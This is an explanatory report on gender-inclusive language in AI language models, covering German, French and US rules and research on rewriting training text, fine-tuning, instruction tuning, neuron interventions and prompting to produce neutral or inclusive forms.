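Unrequested changes toward inclusive forms are more contentious than changes away from them. A model that turns "chairman" into "chairperson" during a proofread promotes inclusion but overrides the author. Suggesting the change instead would partly serve both inclusion and the author's control over the text.

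### Rules in Germany and France

German restrictions differ between states and institutions. *Geschlechtergerechte Sprache verbieten?* (Tews, 2024) lists bans on signs inside words in the schools of Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein since 2021 and of Saxony-Anhalt since 2023, followed by bans in Bavaria's authorities and schools and Hesse's state administration. Bavaria's cabinet adopted its ban for state authorities in March 2024. The interior minister presented it as a clarification, because the authorities already had to follow the official spelling rules (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Herrmann*, 2024).

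These bans still allow several inclusive forms. Bavarian schools can write "Schülerinnen und Schüler", as Stolt (2024) explains in *Die Relevanz von gendergerechter Sprache*. The Hesse rule, quoted by the teachers' union GEW Hessen (2024), prefers such pairs, with the feminine form first, and permits neutral rephrasing. The rules therefore restrict the inclusion of non-binary people much more than that of women. Tews opposes them for this reason, arguing that they entrench a division of German into masculine and feminine.

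The restrictions were still uneven in late 2026. In June, the Free Voters, a party in Bavaria's governing coalition, kept a new rule on gendered language out of the state's higher education law, according to ntv's *Freie Wähler verhindern Gender-Regelung in Hochschulgesetz* (2026). A survey by *Der Spiegel*, summarised in *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026), found that the Foreign Office is the only federal ministry that strictly monitors a ban.

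In 2025, the German Foreign Office under Johann Wadephul decided to drop the gender star, which his predecessor had introduced. *Germany bans gender-neutral language in foreign ministry* (2026), citing reports in *Der Spiegel* and *The Telegraph*, reports that the ministry uses AI to find and remove the remaining stars. The ministry made this choice, so a program that carries it out is not showing conservativity. The example shows that a model that reliably follows instructions about gendered wording is as useful to opponents of inclusive forms as it is to supporters.

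Lawyers dispute whether the bans are legal. *Rechtliche Einschätzung staatlicher „Genderverbote“* (2024) argues that they raise problems under anti-discrimination law, because Germany's constitution requires state bodies not to discriminate. Lembke (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung*, goes further and calls the bans unconstitutional. University equality officers, who have a stake in the matter, commissioned her opinion. Neither document is a court ruling, so neither settles the question.

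The French government has similarly rejected punctuation inside words while accepting some other inclusive wording. In 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe told ministries not to use "inclusive writing" in official texts, but asked them to use feminine job titles for women and to write "le candidat ou la candidate" in recruitment notices. A 2021 circular from the education ministry rejected the use of the raised dot, as in "étudiant·e·s", in schools.

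These German and French rules bind public employees and institutions, not the companies that build models. A Bavarian office needs a model that can write without the gender star, but the developer can provide a setting for that office without changing the default for other users.

### US government purchases

The United States has no comparable rule on spelling, but it sets conditions on the AI its federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts or can readily see those judgments.

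The order gives no rule for pronouns or role nouns, but it lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to. One of its examples is an unnamed model's statement that a user should not misgender somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gizmodo traces this example to questions critics asked Google's Gemini about Caitlyn Jenner. The answer was a poor moral judgment, but it has little to do with everyday wording, since a model can call Jenner "she" and still answer that preventing a nuclear war matters more.

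Three later documents put the order into practice.

| Date | Document | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles |
| October 2026 | Contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much federal purchasing | Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers |
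| October 2026 | Pentagon memo | Compliance is mandatory, with template wording for contracts |

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and for a way to report outputs that violate the principles. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not mention gendered wording either.

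The GSA clause is milder than earlier drafts in that the agency removed the wording that banned "partisan or ideological judgments", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon's memo, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, came a day after the clause took effect and still cites the original order.

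Applying these terms to inclusive language requires interpretation. A model that writes "they" for Sam after the user has stated Sam's pronouns seems safe, because the user prompted the choice. "A doctor should wash their hands" is ordinary English and would be hard to call ideological. A model that corrects a user's "he" to "they" without being asked is riskier, since an agency could call the correction unsolicited. Suppliers who are unsure might avoid inclusive wording more than the terms require, especially because the order makes them pay to remove a model if an agency ends a contract over noncompliance.

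Developers can also keep an inclusive default under the order, because suppliers can satisfy its neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could publish a rule such as "use the pronoun the user gives, and 'they' for a person whose gender is unknown", which users could then see and object to. The order applies only to government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers. However, a company that sells one model to both might prefer a single policy.

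### Is any default neutral?

A model writing about a doctor whose gender is unknown has to choose a pronoun or avoid using one. "He" follows an older convention that makes readers think of men, some readers dislike "they" for a single person, and "he or she" leaves out non-binary people. The model can rephrase the sentence to avoid the choice where the language allows it, but always avoiding gender can hide a shortage of female characters, as in the animal stories.

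Leaving a pretrained model unchanged is not neutral, because its developer chose the training text and the filters. If the developer knows that the model favours "he", releasing it unchanged is also a choice.

However, adjusting a model toward "they" is deliberate, whereas its preference for "he" may be a side effect of the training text. The US order restricts only judgments that developers encode "intentionally". In practice, such a rule favours whatever the training text already contains. A developer can keep an old masculine default without breaking the rule, but might have to justify replacing it with a neutral one.

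None of this shows that inclusive defaults are right. If no default is neutral, neither side can defend its preferred form just by calling it neutral. Both have to compare the consequences, such as how many people a form excludes, how many it annoys or confuses, and how well it matches what people now write. For an unknown person in English, that comparison favours "they" or a plural sentence, because both are long established and exclude nobody. The answer is much less clear for the German gender star, which includes the most people but which schools and many public offices cannot use.

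A default matters less when people can easily change it. A user who dislikes the gender star can tell a chatbot to stop writing it, provided the model follows such instructions reliably. But someone reading a leaflet or job advertisement that a model wrote can't change how it was written, so developers who rely on user settings still have to decide what those readers will see when nobody has changed the settings.

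## How can models be updated toward inclusive language, and how well does it work?

Developers can rewrite a model's training text, train the model further on extra examples, alter its internal activity while it runs, or put instructions in the prompt. Extra training has produced the largest measured gains, sometimes with very little text. Prompting takes far fewer resources, but prompted models often identify where neutral wording is needed and still fail to produce it.

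### Rewriting the training text

Models reproduce the forms in their training text, so the most thorough method is to change that text. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced a model's bias this way, but they only swapped "he" and "she", which requires no other changes to the sentence. Changing "he" to "they" also affects the verbs, so it takes a more complex program.

In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) built a system that rewrites English sentences in inclusive language. It rewrites "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" in three steps.

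| Step | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace words from a fixed list | His dream is to be a firefighter when they grows up. |
| Repair the verbs | His dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up. |
| Choose between "their" and "theirs" | Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up. |

To correct the verbs, a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) finds the subject of each one. The subject of "grows" was "he", so the verb becomes "grow". The subject of "is" is "dream", so that verb does not change. Finally, GPT-2 calculates the perplexity of the sentence with "Their" and with "Theirs", and the program keeps the version with lower perplexity.

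The researchers ran these rules on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a small neural network on the resulting sentence pairs. The network corrected some of the mistakes in its training data. For example, the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser had missed the second verb, but the network wrote "dance".

Sun and colleagues tested both the rules and the network on 500 sentences from tweets, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words per hundred. The original sentences had a rate of 12.4% because their gendered words counted as errors. The rules reduced this to 0.63% and the network to 0.99%. Nearly half of the network's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other rare symbols.

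*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) presents a similar pair of systems, one rule-based and one neural, with a grammar checker to repair the verbs. On Reddit sentences, the neural system had an error rate of 0.02%, compared with 0.52% for the rule-based one. The rule-based system sometimes changed "He's worked" to "They are worked", a mistake the neural system mostly avoided.

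These low error rates apply to a simple task. Sun and colleagues designed their system for sentences about one person, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues' system can't change one person's pronouns while leaving another's unchanged. It would turn "She gave him her keys" into "They gave them their keys", which is grammatical but no longer shows who owned the keys.

General models can now remove gender from text without a purpose-built program. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 to do this with English sentences. The best prompt succeeded on 96 of 100 hand-checked sentences, and in most of the failures the model neutralised too much.

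Rewriting French requires more changes per sentence. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, replaced masculine plurals with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender does not depend on who is in the group. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). The new noun is singular, so the article, adjective and verb must become singular too.

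In 500 test sentences, the French rules gave these dependent words the correct form 75.35% of the time, compared with 73.01% for existing software alone. About a quarter were still wrong, so a model trained on such text could learn the errors along with the neutral nouns. Doyen and Todirascu also trained two small models on the rules' output and tested Claude 3 Opus, which performed almost as well as the rules when given their dictionary.

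The system can only rewrite sentences that contain a noun from its dictionary. Of the dictionary's 315 entries, 164 are words for the speakers of a language, such as "anglophonie" (the English-speaking world). Substituting a collective noun can also alter the meaning. "Soldats" (soldiers) could become the French for "army", "battalion", "infantry" or "regiment", but none of these would suit a sentence about three soldiers on leave. However, collective nouns include non-binary people and need no new spelling, which makes them less contentious in France than the raised dot.

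Rewritten text affects a model only if the model trains on it. The 2021 studies just rewrote text, but in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tried to reduce gender bias by fine-tuning language models on gender-inclusive wording, that is, by training finished models further on a smaller amount of text. Such training can have a strong effect. After it, the GPT-2 models that Bartl and colleagues later examined preferred "they" even after a gendered noun, when the text had already given the person's gender.

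### Adding examples of new forms

A developer can also keep the old text and add copies of some sentences that use the new form, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Björklund and Devinney (2023) used it on Swedish taggers, programs that label each word's part of speech. *Transforming Dutch* (van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) reports that putting "hen" in 2% of the training sentences was enough to close the gap with the gendered pronouns.

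Van Boven and colleagues measured how few examples a coreference resolution program needs to learn the Dutch pronouns "hen" and "die", which many non-binary people use. Both words also have older uses, "hen" as "them" and "die" as "that" or "who". The researchers' main collection of text had 861 documents and about a million words, but it never used either word for an individual non-binary person.

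They replaced every "he" and "she" with "hen" in half of the training documents and with "die" in the other half, then trained an already trained system further on these documents. The table shows how often the system linked a pronoun to at least one earlier mention of the same person.

| Extra training documents | "hij" (he) | "zij" (she) | "hen" | "die" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 86.7% | 78.8% | 65.8% |
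| 7 | 91.4% | 90.3% | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| 30 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| 62 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| 625 | 90.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Seven documents gave more than half the improvement that all 625 gave. If they were of average length, they contained about 8,000 words and 140 of the swapped pronouns. The starting point varied between training runs. Over five runs, the full set raised the average for "die" from 57.5% to 89.6%.

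The side effects were small. Accuracy on "hij" and "zij" rose slightly, even though the extra documents contained neither as a singular pronoun, but the system's overall score on the original test documents fell by 0.58 points. The trained system also got better at handling neopronouns it had never seen, so it must have learned something more general than how to handle two particular words.

In a second method, which failed, Van Boven and colleagues replaced the pronouns with labels such as "subject" and "object", hoping that the system would learn to treat any word in that position as a pronoun. After further training on these texts, it still resolved only 72.9% of "hen" and 57.2% of "die", apparently because it needed training on the words themselves.

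The test documents came from the same swapping program as the training documents, so the system might do worse on text that non-binary people have written about themselves. The task was also easier than writing, because the system only had to recognise the pronoun.

A few hundred examples seem enough to teach a language model a new use of a familiar word. Unfamiliar words can require more than examples, since whole-word tokens helped the small Pythia models with "xe" far more than extra text did. No study has measured how many examples a large chatbot needs before it writes a new form without a reminder.

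### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, teaches a model using requests paired with good answers. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, used it to teach models inclusive Polish. The task is demanding because Polish past-tense verbs also show gender. To include women, a writer has to translate "they walked" as something like "szli i szły", with both a masculine and a feminine verb.

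Two people rewrote each text in an inclusive style, and a third reviewed the result. The texts included laws, news and stories. The collection has 23,532 proofreading examples for training and 5,278 for testing. Almost 78% of the changes name both women and men, either in full or with a slash or star, and the rest use neutral or feminine wording.

The researchers also wrote guidelines that they could add as a system prompt. These list wording to avoid, suggest alternatives and explain which other words have to agree grammatically. A model following them must change masculine generics but keep masculine nouns that refer to men. It must also keep words like "komitet" (committee), which is grammatically masculine but doesn't refer to a person, and "rodzic" (parent), which is masculine in form but already includes everyone.

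The table gives results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters that did best after training. Precision is the share of words the model introduced that also appear in the human editors' version. Recall is the share of words the human editors introduced that the model also introduced.

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 1.2% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
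| English guidelines in the prompt | 1.7% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 72.7% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Instruction tuning and English guidelines | 58.7% | 59.2% | 59.0% |

The improvement from 0.5% to 68.7% makes the untrained model look worse than it was. Its precision was 0.4% because it changed many words that had nothing to do with gender, which shows poor proofreading rather than a preference for masculine forms. Recall better measures whether it could write inclusive Polish. The guidelines improved recall somewhat and training improved it a great deal, though the trained model still missed about a third of the required words.

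Adding the guidelines to the trained model made it worse, and the Polish version lowered F1 to 41.2%. Wróblewska and Żuk suggest that training had already taught the model what the guidelines contain. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. Two other models, one Polish and one multilingual, reached about 60% after training.

The proofreading model's score on a general Polish knowledge test fell only slightly after training, from 56.56% to 55.74%. The training method limits such damage by keeping the original model's weights fixed and adjusting only a small set of added ones.

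The training had a more serious side effect on translation into Polish. Wróblewska and Żuk measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, from 0 to 100. After training on a large translation set, Bielik's score rose from 47.6 to 57.3 for translating inclusive Polish into English, but fell from 41.5 to 34.3 in the other direction on the human-written test. BLEU can penalise a good translation that uses different words, but the human translations in this test were themselves inclusive, so the trained model should have had an advantage. The paper's conclusion that the training does not reduce translation quality is therefore doubtful for translation into Polish.

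### Changing a finished model's internal activity

Some researchers leave the model's learned numbers alone and intervene while it produces text. You and colleagues looked for neurons, small units inside each layer, that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. They studied Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Their larger dataset supplied 6,880 sentences of each kind for the search. One of the three measures they combined was the effect size:

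d = (mean on neutral sentences − mean on the others) / √((variance on neutral + variance on the others) / 2)

Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.8 on neutral sentences and 0.5 on the others, with a variance of 0.09 in both cases. The averages differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3, so the effect size is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. A neuron that was clearly more active on one kind of sentence went on the list for that kind.

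The researchers then asked the model to rewrite sentences in a neutral form while they switched off the neurons on the masculine and feminine lists. Compared with the same request without this intervention, the share of neutral words rose in only one of four tests, by 0.22 percentage points, or about one extra neutral word in 450. It fell slightly or stayed the same in the other three. The method worked more reliably for feminine and masculine targets, although most of those gains were also below one percentage point.

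Human ratings were more favourable. Two people judged 200 rewrites with the intervention and 200 without it. On average, they found the requested gender or neutrality in 97% of the rewrites with the intervention and 86% of those without it. One rater thought the intervention preserved the meaning slightly more often, but the other thought it did so less often (86% instead of 93%). The ratings combine all three targets, so the improvement could come mostly from the masculine and feminine rewrites. You and colleagues acknowledge that their search may pick up unrelated neurons, especially for neutral language.

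A related technique tries to shift a model toward another period. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, compared a model's internal activity on texts from two periods and added the difference while the model was running:

v = average activity on target-period text − average activity on training-period text

new activity = activity + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the push. A positive value moves the model toward the target period, and a negative value back toward the training period. The method requires no retraining, and the texts need no labels except their dates.

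Shin and colleagues tested small models on three sorting tasks. The largest gain in accuracy was 19.2%, but typical gains were much smaller. Averaged over the training years, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.9% for matching research papers to conferences, from 69.4% to 71.7% for matching tweets to political parties, and from 78.5% to 79.0% for matching articles to news publishers.

They did not test gendered forms or any task in which the model writes text, and one of their results suggests that the method would not transfer easily. Pushing a model toward the target period helped when the mix of categories had changed, for instance when one party's tweets had become more common, but pushing it back toward the training period worked better when the vocabulary had changed. A new pronoun is a change of vocabulary, so a backward push might help a model read "xe", but a developer who wants the model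 to write it would presumably need a forward push.

The difference between two periods also includes everything else that changed, such as the topics people wrote about. For inclusive language, comparing sentences that differ only in the gendered form would make more sense.

### Instructions in the prompt

Prompting requires no retraining and takes effect immediately, but the gains vary. A German system prompt still left most of Mistral 7B's answers gendered, while worked examples made LLaMA-7B much better at using neopronouns. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) used translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek to examine why instructions often fail.

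The mGeNTE test set has 1,500 sentences per language, based on debates in the European Parliament. Half of the English sentences indicate the gender of the people mentioned, as in one about a commissioner who is later called "he". The other half leave it open, as in "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". A good translator keeps the gender where the English gives it and otherwise uses neutral wording. For example, the usual German translation of "pensioners" is the masculine "die Rentner", but a neutral version could be "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement).

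Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt contained the rule and four worked examples. Some also included guidelines that recommended neutral synonyms and rephrasing, and ruled out paired forms and new endings. The models had to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it.

The labels were mostly right, with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.94 depending on the model and language. The models also translated sentences with a known gender correctly almost always. But after labelling a sentence "neutral", they often wrote a gendered translation, in many cases more than half the time. Greek and Italian had the lowest rates of neutral translation.

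Models did best when given both guidelines and a sentence telling them they were specialists in gender-neutral language, and worst when given neither. Larger models benefited more from this help. Without it, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did no better than the small models.

The researchers then estimated which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen2.5, the best model. Its labels depended mainly on the task description. Its neutral translations depended much more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations among the examples. The label influenced gendered and neutral translations about equally, so asking a model to decide first whether neutrality is appropriate may do little to make it write neutrally. Adding neutral translations to the prompt for the model to copy from would probably help more.

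Copying has limits, though, because there is no single way to make wording neutral. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three chose the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. The scoring was also strict, since a single gendered reference to a person made the whole translation count as gendered. GPT-4o did the scoring and agreed with human judgements on 92% of 1,000 translations, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the labels and the translations. All five models date from 2024, and stronger models may have narrowed that gap.

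### Recurring failures

Grammatical errors are a bigger problem in languages where more words agree with each other. *GFG*, a set of Italian tests by Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues (2024), includes an English sentence whose speaker says that after an accident "they took me to the hospital" and "I stayed there" for a month. The English doesn't show the speaker's gender, but in Italian "took" and "stayed" become "portato" and "rimasto" for a man, or "portata" and "rimasta" for a woman. One non-binary spelling replaces the last letter of both words with "ə". A model that changed only one of them would produce a sentence with mixed genders. Training examples written by people, like the Polish ones, don't pass on an automatic rewriter's errors, but they take far more work to produce.

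Updated models may also use neutral language for people whose gender is known. Frenda and colleagues argue that a model should not neutralise gender when it is known or relevant. The models in the mGeNTE test seldom did so, perhaps because their prompts included both gendered and neutral examples. The risk is higher when every training example replaces "he" and "she" with "they", as in the text used to train the GPT-2 models. An obvious safeguard is to add examples that should stay unchanged. Sun and colleagues used such sentences for 30% of their network's training data and found that this improved its performance, although the sentences had no gender to preserve.

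Neutral wording can remove references to women specifically. The English rewriter from Vanmassenhove and colleagues can optionally change "actress" to "actor" and "heroine" to "hero", in line with European Parliament guidelines. Many people now regard "actor" as neutral, but it is also the traditional word for a man. The mGeNTE sentences include a clearer case, in which a speaker states that "we women" suffer most in war zones. Savoldi and colleagues count the gendered translation as correct here, but they also had translators write neutral versions of such sentences for comparison. Two of the three German versions of this sentence have only "wir" (we), so the statement is no longer about women.

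The choice of training examples or test answers can favour one group over another. The rewriting test in *GFG* accepts only wording that hides gender or uses a new ending, so "i professori e le professoresse" (male and female professors) would fail. Training a model to do well on this test would discourage a form that names women. The Polish examples, by contrast, mostly name women and men and leave out non-binary forms, which Wróblewska and Żuk consider not yet standardised.

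Usage also keeps changing after a model is updated. In 2016, about 500 members of the Dutch transgender community voted on a gender-neutral pronoun and preferred "hen" to "die". By 2024, non-binary people were increasingly using both. A developer who had taught a model only "hen" after the vote would have had to add "die" later. Going by the results of van Boven and colleagues, training on a few dozen documents would achieve much of that second update, at least for recognising the pronoun.

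Wróblewska and Żuk allowed for changes in Polish by using a notation for role nouns that has room for a third ending, as in "urzędni\*k/czka/cze" (official), where "-cze" is a possible non-binary form. They left that ending out of the current examples but could add it once Polish speakers have settled on it. The trained models would then need more training to learn it, as would any new model released in the meantime.
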